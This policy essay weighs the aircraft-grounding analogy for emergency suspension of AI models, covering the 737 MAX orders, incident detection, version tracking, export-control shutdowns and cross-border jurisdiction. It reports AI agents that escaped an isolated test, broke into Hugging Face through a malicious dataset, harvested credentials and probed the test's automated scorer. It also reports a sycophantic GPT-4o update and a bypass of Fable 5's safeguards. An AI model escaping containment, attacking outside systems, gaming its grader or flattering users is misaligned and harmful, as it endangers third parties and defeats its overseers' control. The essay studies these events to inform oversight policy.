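# Where the aircraft grounding analogy breaks down for emergency suspension of AI

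## How an aircraft grounding works and what it depends on

A grounding order bars every aircraft of a named type in an aviation regulator's jurisdiction from flying until the regulator lifts or changes the order. It applies even to the great majority in which nobody has found a fault. Regulators seldom issue these orders, but they can take effect within hours. Some people now want governments to hold a similar power over artificial intelligence, so that they could take a model out of use if it proved dangerous. Whether a government could do this depends on more than legal authority, because a grounding also relies on facts about aircraft that the law did not create.

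Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for such a power in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He puts today's most capable models in the same class as cars, aircraft and drugs, as technologies that are essential to a modern economy but can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. He wants AI regulation to follow the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Developers would have to submit their most advanced models to technical testing and audit, and a model that fell short of high safety standards would have its release "blocked or reversed".

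The essay proposes that independent testers examine every model above a set amount of training computation for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control over the system, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or deter deployment based on that assessment, but only for those four risks and with protections against political favouritism. The testers could be a public agency or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would have to guard their models against theft and report safety incidents promptly. Anthropic's companion page, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes applying the rules to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending, and scaling fines with global revenue.

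Almost all of Amodei's proposal applies before release, so it resembles the FAA's approval of a new design more than a grounding. He does not set out how a government would reverse a release once people are using the model. Congress has not enacted a regime for stopping AI systems either, as Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*. The government used export controls when it forced two Anthropic models out of service in June 2026. Amodei also expects the aircraft comparison to stop applying eventually, because the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and might then need stricter rules.

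A trained model consists of a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, it is an open-weight model. A cloud-served model runs on its provider's or a host's servers, and users reach it over the internet. Other software sends it requests through an interface called an API. Compute means the specialised processors used to train and run models, and the data centres that house them.

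### The power to ground

In the United States, the power to ground aircraft comes from one short subsection of federal law, 49 U.S.C. 46105(c). Ordinarily, the FAA must give an order a reasonable time to take effect, include findings of fact in it and serve it on the people it affects. The subsection lifts those requirements when the administrator "is of the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety and requires immediate action. The administrator may then issue orders at once, with or without notice and without the usual procedures of administrative law, but the agency must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency.

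An order under this power that forbids flying is called an emergency order of prohibition. An airworthiness directive, by contrast, is a binding rule that requires operators to inspect or repair a named aircraft type, sometimes before it may fly again. The FAA normally proposes a directive, collects comments and then issues a final rule, but it issues an emergency directive without waiting for comments. Roughly, regulators use a directive when they know what operators should do to the aircraft and a prohibition when they don't. The distinction is not strict, since European regulators have grounded a type with an emergency directive whose only instruction was not to fly it.

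No single agency can ground an aircraft type worldwide, because the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, divides authority among states. Each state has exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. The state that registers an aircraft also certifies it as airworthy, and under Article 33 other states must recognise that certificate if the standards behind it meet the treaty's minimum. The state of design is the one whose authority approved the manufacturer's design, which for a Boeing aircraft is the United States. Annex 8 to the convention requires it to send safety information about the type to other authorities, which must then take appropriate action.

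### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737-8 of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The 737-8 and the closely related 737-9 make up the 737 MAX series. Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, which added instructions to the flight manual for pilots to follow if the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) began moving on its own. 737 MAX aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a software change, which the FAA expected to make mandatory by April 2019.

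On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737-8 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. The next day the FAA sent other authorities a *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019). It counted 387 aircraft of the series worldwide, 74 of them on the US register, and named 59 operators. It also said the FAA did not yet have data "to draw any conclusions or take any actions".

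That same day, China's regulator gave domestic airlines until 6 p.m. local time, about 28 hours after the crash, to stop commercial flights, according to Reuters' *China suspends commercial operations of Boeing 737-8 planes* (2019). The order covered 96 aircraft by the count in Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019), or about a quarter of the world fleet. The regulator's brief explanation was that both aircraft were newly delivered and crashed during take-off, so the accidents had "some degree of similarity", as DW quoted it in *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019). Investigators had found the Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorders only that day.

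The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed on 12 March, suspending all flights by the two models from 19:00 UTC. Its reason, given in the *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2019), was that similar causes behind the two accidents "cannot be excluded". EASA needed a second document to cover foreign airlines. The *Safety Directive* (2019), issued the same day, barred their commercial 737 MAX flights into, within or out of the EU.

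The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March, after EASA and at least 42 countries had already done so, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*. The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited new information from the wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after take-off and refined satellite tracking of the flight path, which together pointed to "the possibility of a shared cause". The order applied to US operators anywhere and all operators in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their "soonest planned landing" but could not take off again. Airlines could apply for special permits to fly empty aircraft to storage or repair. A carrier that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate, and a pilot faced a fine of up to $1,466 per flight or the loss of a licence. Anyone with a substantial interest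 had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

The grounding lasted twenty months. The FAA traced the danger to a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it gave a falsely high reading, an automated function called MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while warnings distracted the crew. Boeing's new software compares two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. It also allows only one activation for each high reading.

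Testing the redesign took far longer than writing the grounding order. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists software audits, failure tests, workload trials with airline crews, certification flights and a training evaluation run jointly with the authorities of Brazil, Canada and Europe. A panel of experts who had not worked on the original certification also reviewed the redesign. The FAA received about 230 public submissions on the proposed directive, some asking it to ban the aircraft permanently. It replied that it had no factual basis for a ban once the fault was corrected.

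On 18 November 2020 the FAA issued the final directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). Before flying an aircraft again, operators had to install a named software version on both flight control computers and check its part number. They also had to update the display software and the flight manual, reroute wiring, test the sensors and make a readiness flight without passengers. The FAA estimated that the flight control software would take one hour of labour and the wiring up to 79. On the same day, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) lifted the prohibition in stages. For the 72 aircraft then on the US register, the prohibition ended only when the directive took legal effect, so none of them could legally carry passengers again until it was repaired.

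### Six conditions

The power in the statute would have achieved little by itself. The order relied on at least six other things:

1. The failure was visible.
2. The aircraft belonged to a fixed type with a name.
3. Registers located every copy.
4. States physically controlled the airspace and airports that the aircraft needed.
5. Other states respected the authority that had approved the design.
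6. There was a tested route back to service.

An AI model may meet some of these conditions and not others, and even for the 737 MAX some held better than others.

The visibility of crashes mattered because none of the three regulators knew the cause when it acted. They were responding to two crashes of the same aircraft type within five months. A crash has a known time, place and set of victims, and it leaves debris for investigators to examine, so a regulator can ground an aircraft type because its crashes look similar and find the explanation afterwards. Even so, the first crash had led only to a change to the manual. In 2013, the FAA had also waited for a second incident before it grounded the Boeing 787 over overheating batteries.

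Evidence from two aircraft can count against all 387 because they are the same type. Every aircraft of one type must match an approved type design, so a design fault in one is very probably a fault in all of them. The same rule covers software. The 2020 directive allowed later versions of the flight control software only if the FAA had approved them as part of the type design, so an airline could not get out of the order simply by updating the software. When airlines asked for blanket permission to use later repair instructions, the FAA answered that a directive cannot refer to a document that does not yet exist. Regulators used a directive against a software fault again in November 2025, on the Airbus A320.

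A grounding relies on both registers and physical control. The FAA could give the number of aircraft and the names of their operators within a day of the second crash, and its later directive relied on a Boeing bulletin that identified individual aircraft by production number. Each of those aircraft needs a runway, a licensed crew and permission to enter controlled airspace. Air traffic control would have seen any operator defying the order.

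Of the conditions for a grounding, the 737 MAX case supports respect for the lead authority least clearly. In March 2019, several states closed their airspace to every 737 MAX, whoever operated it, while the FAA still stood by the aircraft. FlightGlobal notes in *Why the Max grounding challenged principle of mutual recognition* that this appeared to contradict the duty to recognise other states' certificates. The worldwide stop was therefore the result of many national decisions. A common name for the aircraft and a common system of certificates were enough for those states to stop it. The FAA's standing mattered more for the return to service. It sent its directive to the other authorities and expected them to adopt similar requirements. It also reserved the right to restrict US airspace for aircraft from any state that required neither the new design nor an equally safe alternative.

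Regulators could ground the aircraft type on limited evidence partly because they had an established procedure for finding the fault, approving a correction and checking it on each aircraft before it flew again. Without such a procedure, an emergency order either becomes permanent or ends when political pressure grows strong enough.

Regulators are also more willing to ground aircraft because a parked aircraft is safe. The danger is in flight, which is why the FAA let airborne aircraft land and EASA allowed only a single non-commercial flight to a place of repair. The costs can be enormous, since the 737 MAX brought in almost a third of Boeing's operating profit, but they fall mainly on the manufacturer, the airlines and passengers who need another flight. Grounding a sound aircraft by mistake wastes a great deal of money, but leaving a faulty one in service may lead to another crash.

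## Detecting the fault and identifying what to suspend

When the second 737 MAX crashed, regulators knew within hours that something had gone wrong and which aircraft type a grounding order would have to cover. A government would need the same information to suspend an AI model, but it might not notice the harm for months, and even then it might not know which model was responsible.

### Harm spread over many users

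Some AI failures are as visible as a plane crash, for instance when a driverless car hits a pedestrian. But AI can also add to harms that already happen without it, such as fraud, data breaches and self-harm. Each case usually also involves a human decision, and any of several models could have contributed to it. A regulator would see only a change in how often these harms occur.

Suppose that a type of fraud occurs 400 times a month on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and that a new model adds 20 cases a month. After *n* months the model has added 20*n* cases, while the chance variation in the total has a standard deviation of 20√*n*. The excess is therefore √*n* standard deviations, and it takes nine months to reach three, a common threshold for ruling out chance. By then the model has added 180 cases. A model that added 10 cases a month would take three years to reach the threshold.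 These figures are optimistic because they assume that the regulator knows the old rate exactly and that nothing else changes it. A 5% rise in fraud from an unrelated cause would produce the same excess as the first model.

Large effects show up much faster, but their size doesn't reveal the cause. If reports of data breaches quadrupled within a few months, the rise would be obvious without a statistical test, and AI might well have played a part in many of the attacks. But the attackers could have used several models, including open-weight ones on their own machines, and some might have used none. A regulator with the power to suspend any model would not know from the number of breaches which one to suspend.

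Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, provides the most systematic evidence on how often harmful AI systems are stopped. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents, and Perez settled their disagreements under a fixed procedure. After excluding 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, Perez found that nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213, about 80%. In the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, agencies or governments ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. An automatic cutoff inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

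Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 cases somebody had the means and did not use them. In the remaining 632 a stop was possible in principle but some necessary element did not exist. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. The balance reverses for agentic systems, meaning those that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision:

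| Type of system | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

The totals support a grounding power for AI much less than they seem to, even though authority was missing four times as often as technology.

Perez codes deepfakes and other fabricated media as legal gaps, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a cross-border legal remedy. A power to suspend a named model would not fill most of those gaps, because people can make deepfakes with many other tools. The agentic figures are closer to the emergencies Amodei has in mind, but they are small. Only six of the 30 technical gaps involve software agents, while 15 involve vehicles and eight involve robots.

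The data have other weaknesses. The database holds only reported incidents, so it probably misses systems that operators quietly switched off before any harm occurred. In about 80% of incidents, the two coders agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the coders had agreed and changed five. There is no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps.

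The definition of a stop also seems hard to apply. A shopping mall docked its security robots within days of one running into a child, but this doesn't count as a stop because the harm was already over. Yet Uber's suspension of self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian does count, as does the grounding of the 737 MAX. The 80% figure is reasonable evidence that interruptions are rare, but it doesn't measure precisely how rare.

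### An attack with no known source

Some AI incidents are much easier to notice. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. They entered its production systems on 11 July and the company cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later. By then it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and knew that the agents had got in through a malicious dataset and then collected credentials. It did not know which model was behind them, or even whether it was cloud-served or open-weight.

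On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. They had broken out of an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability, and had attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the solutions to the test. According to Perez, OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its agents.

During that time, a regulator would have had clear evidence of an emergency but no model to name in an order. Naming OpenAI's public products would not have been enough, since one of the models was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Hugging Face ended the attack by shutting the agents out of its systems, which it could do without knowing where they came from.

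Aviation has better ways of resolving this kind of uncertainty. Airliners carry crash-resistant recorders, and Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention requires the state where an accident happens to open an investigation independent of the airline and the manufacturer. AI incident-reporting laws depend much more on what the developer notices and discloses.

California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days after discovery to report a critical safety incident. The deadline falls to 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. Loss of control over a model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), so the Hugging Face intrusion would not have qualified under that heading. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and also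 lets members of the public file reports. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. That list does not include the model's version or its logs.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, the provider must report once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed its main obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. In all three jurisdictions, a developer has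 to connect the event with its own model before it can file a useful report, and nobody had made that connection at Hugging Face.

The nearest thing to a crash investigation came when OpenAI brought in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had first described models fixated on finding the test's solutions, but Perez recounts that in August the two groups reported a different aim. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 had joined an attack aimed mainly at understanding how the automated scorer worked. This evidence was valuable, but it came six weeks after the attack and depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

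### What the order would name

Once a regulator has identified the provider, it still has to decide what to suspend. An aircraft type name refers to one approved design, but a provider can change an AI service without renaming it. The provider can replace the model's weights, rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), adjust the filters that screen requests and answers, or route some requests to a different model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act is tacitly based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is doubtful for AI agents in particular.

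On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The company had already made several major updates under the same name, and it did not announce this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had produced good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

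By Sunday OpenAI had enough evidence to act. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

If a regulator had ordered the suspension of "GPT-4o" that Saturday, the order would have covered both the faulty version and the sound one that replaced it. A narrower order would have had to identify the update by its date, because the product's name had not changed. By Tuesday evening, the service called GPT-4o would no longer have had the fault.

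A regulator would also find it hard to check from outside which version a provider was running. Researchers have had more success at the easier task of detecting that something has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a single letter every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the first piece of text in its reply, which shift with even slight changes to the model. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two declined to give details. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the working endpoints on one large marketplace returned the necessary probabilities.

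Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that last restriction in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts on which two opening words are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model noticeably shifts how often each word appears. Providers need such tools too. The paper cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that took the company weeks to detect and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

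Identifying the model is harder. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of a compressed copy, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Asking the models about themselves revealed their family and developer, but rarely their size or whether they were compressed.

A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026) from TokenRhythm Technologies, checks whether a provider is secretly sending some requests to a different model. When a tenth of requests were diverted, 200 requests were enough to catch the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But the test almost never caught it in one setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. A regulator would face much the same problem if a provider kept sending some traffic to a suspended version. The test also requires the weights of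 the model the provider claims to be running, which outsiders do not have for a closed model such as GPT-4o. A regulator would probably need access to the provider's records or servers to enforce an order against one version.

If a suspension order names a specific version of a model, the provider could comply by releasing a slightly altered model with the same fault. The FAA prevented this with the 737 MAX by requiring its approval for any later software, but no AI regulator approves each model update.

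An order could instead name a capability, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network, and so cover successors and copies. The regulator would then have to test which models had the capability, which is difficult within hours, and the order might stop competitors' models that had caused no harm. The test results would also depend on each model's safeguards. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, so they were more dangerous there than the same models would be with normal safeguards.

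A suspension order that names a service is the simplest to enforce, because the provider knows what it operates and can switch it off whatever version is running. Existing law tends to take this approach. Perez surveyed forty AI-governance instruments and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of those apply to an AI system in operation, and the other four apply to a service or its use. However, a service order also takes sound versions away from every user, while the same model may remain available through another service.

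The FAA's 737 MAX orders suggest a way to act both quickly and precisely. The agency first prohibited flights by whole aircraft models and only later specified the software that would make them safe. An AI regulator could likewise suspend a service at once, require the provider to identify the faulty version and where else it is used, and then narrow the order.

### Repair without withdrawal

Aircraft software changes too, which narrows the contrast with AI. In October 2025 a JetBlue A320 pitched down without any command from its pilots. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer, and on 28 November EASA issued an emergency directive. It required airlines to fix the affected aircraft, about 6,000 by Airbus's count, before flying passengers in them again. For most, the fix was to reinstall an earlier version of the software, which took a few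 hours.

OpenAI's remedy for GPT-4o was also to go back to the previous version. But EASA could name the computer and the software it ran, and airlines could look up which aircraft had them. Regulators can therefore cope with changing software if somebody numbers and records each version, and a law could require AI providers to do this.

Cars are even closer to AI services, because their manufacturers can alter them remotely. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars over Autosteer, its automated steering feature. It carried out the recall through an over-the-air update that added driver-monitoring alerts and restrictions, and as Perez notes, no car had to leave the road. The update may not have solved the problem. In April 2024, after crashes involving cars that had received it, the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

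An AI regulator could order similar repairs, such as requiring a provider to restore an earlier version or block a category of requests. Users would keep most of the service, and the provider might need only a day to comply. Restoring an earlier version works best when an update introduced the fault and a sound version is still available. If a dangerous ability came from the model's original training, every version might have it, and the regulator would have to choose between relying on filters and withdrawing the model. The regulator would also need someone other than the provider to check the repair, since OpenAI's own tests failed to catch the problem with GPT-4o.

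## Suspending a model served from the cloud

A cloud-served model runs only when its provider's servers accept a request, so the provider can stop it without touching anything its users own. Each request specifies a model and includes a key that identifies the customer's account, and the servers check both before running the model. The provider can therefore turn off one model and keep the others running, or cut off one customer by cancelling a key. It can also refuse requests from a region, which it infers mainly from internet addresses and billing details.

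Blocking a kind of use takes more judgement, because the provider has to work out what a request is for. Anthropic does this with classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. They sometimes block harmless ones and let harmful ones through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to block many harmless cybersecurity requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

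A provider always knows which model it is running and which account is paying. It knows less about where a user is, since a virtual private network can hide the user's location, and it often doesn't know a user's nationality. In June 2026, a ban on foreign users led to a shutdown for everyone because the provider couldn't tell which users were foreign.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

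On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of vetted cyber-defenders. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

On the evening of 11 June Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, told US officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source told Axios, but the company left them running.

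The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access without a licence, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes the log of a script that sent Fable the word "hi" about once a minute. The script got a reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error at 9:59.

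The 90-minute deadline in some headlines therefore came from the phone call. It had expired almost three hours before the letter came, and Fable remained available for more than four and a half hours after that. The informal demand failed, but a written order backed by penalties ended every user's access the same evening. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI has no point of control, at least for models whose weights only the provider holds.

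Officials gave their reasons mostly through the press. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. When critics asked why the order covered only one company, an administration official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos.

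Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. It had led Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company also objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds, and said the same standard, if applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company still supported a power to block unsafe models, but only under a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

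Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers had not extracted anything uniquely dangerous, but weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker might have extracted by developing the technique further. EASA also acted on a possibility when it grounded the 737 MAX, but it published its reasoning. The US government published neither its order nor the tests it said it had run.

The suspension also created a safety risk that a grounding usually doesn't. A grounded aircraft can't crash, but software flaws remain open to attack while the model that could find them is switched off. More than 80 security leaders signed an open letter arguing that the suspension took a tool away from defenders while attackers could use comparable models. Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team had fixed, in a single release, 271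 bugs found by an earlier Mythos model.

In this case the loss was probably small, because Fable had been public for only three days. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, made this point in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026). He expected that withdrawing Opus 4.8, an established Anthropic model, would have caused serious outages around the world, since most companies have no tested way to switch automatically to another model.

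### Getting the models back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the bypass. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency judged the first changes inadequate, a US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often.

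On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in his letter he cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on future releases. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July through Anthropic's own services. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms had to restore it separately.

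Nobody had set a standard for this return beforehand. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass is, which leaves governments without an agreed threshold for acting. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

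Stamos contrasted the suspension with aviation, saying that when the FAA grounds a Boeing aircraft, Boeing knows why and exactly what it must do to get it flying again. That overstates what Boeing knew in March 2019, when investigators had not yet established the cause. But Boeing did have published airworthiness rules and an established certification procedure, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate what the test would be and then pass it.

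The order was about foreigners, but it cut off Americans too. When Amodei phoned Lutnick that night to say that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to the official who spoke to Axios. If so, the order was meant to do more than its text required. Commerce probably used an export rule because no US law let it order a model out of service.

### Which state can order a stop

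Under the Chicago Convention a state can close its own airspace to an aircraft type, whoever built it. Cloud services are harder to divide by territory. A clinic in Portugal might use an Irish company's app that sends requests to an American provider's model on servers in Sweden. Portugal could order internet companies to block the app, and Ireland could act against its maker. Sweden could order the data centre to stop running the model, but the provider might move the work to another country. Only the United States has direct authority over the company that can stop the model everywhere.

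The June order therefore cut off users in allied countries whose governments had no say in it. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a French presidential candidate, Bruno Retailleau, warning that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". It also notes that a week earlier the US government had insisted, in a national security memorandum, that no company should be able to cut off AI systems on which American missions depend.

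Even the American legal authority was uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. The department had often sent such letters about semiconductor sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The legal difficulty is that people who use a model through an API never receive it. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might claim to control: the weights, the outputs and use of the running model. Export law fits the weights best, but they stay on the provider's servers. It arguably covers dangerous outputs, such as code for a cyberattack. Applying it to all use of the running model is much more doubtful, but that is what Commerce restricted. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends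 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that three of the department's own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had treated remote use of cloud software as not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the department already had that power.

On 23 June, one customer, Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The court never ruled on whether serving a model to a foreigner is an export, so the government could make the same argument again.

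The European Union has a clearer power on paper. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to limit access to its general-purpose model, take the model off the market or recall it. Companies that refuse risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Perez notes. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, and the EU's postponement of the rules for high-risk systems did not delay it.

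Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Act covers providers that place models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. But a provider could comply by leaving the EU market while still serving the rest of the world. Article 93 also lacks an emergency procedure comparable to the FAA's. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead of a withdrawal, which suits a slow dispute better than a fast-moving attack.

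### Italy's two attempts at a national block

Italy has tested what one country can do when the provider is abroad. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting their data to train its models and did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for Italian internet addresses. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which also ran on an OpenAI model, stayed available.

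On 11 April the Garante published a list of conditions, including a privacy notice, a way to object to the use of personal data and an age check. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. Privacy conditions are easier to specify than protection against cyberattack, but OpenAI knew what it had to do.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured how effective the block was. They found a significant rise in the use of tools to bypass internet restrictions, based on Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They also compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

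The recovery is consistent with programmers quickly finding a way round the block, though some may have gone back to working without ChatGPT. The size of the initial fall is also uncertain. In a later analysis of over 36,000 programmers, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. Neither analysis included data on whether particular people used a VPN to reach ChatGPT, so although people clearly got round the block, the extent is unknown.

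The Garante's order against the Chinese company DeepSeek worked poorly, though a national order had worked reasonably well against a provider that wanted to stay in the Italian market. In January 2025 the Garante asked what personal data DeepSeek's chatbot collected, and the companies behind the service answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still reach the website.

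A determined state can itself block traffic to a model. Perez notes, for example, that China's 2023 rules on generative AI direct the internet regulator to have other bodies take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. If blocking works, it protects people inside the country, but the model keeps running for everyone else, and an attack could still be launched through it from abroad.

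### What an API cut leaves running

A provider can stop a chatbot completely by refusing requests, because nothing happens until the user gets an answer. An AI agent consists of a model and an ordinary program, which may run in different places. The model produces text, such as an instruction to send an email, and the program carries out the instruction with whatever passwords and permissions its owner has given it. Suspending the model does not stop the program.

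Perez identifies six sites at which someone could halt an agent:

| Site | Who usually controls it | Why a halt there may be incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | The program may carry out earlier instructions |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry or use another tool |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | Someone can restart the program elsewhere |
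| The model's servers | Model provider | The program keeps running |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover their purchase, not their operation |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects elsewhere remain, and logs may be lost |

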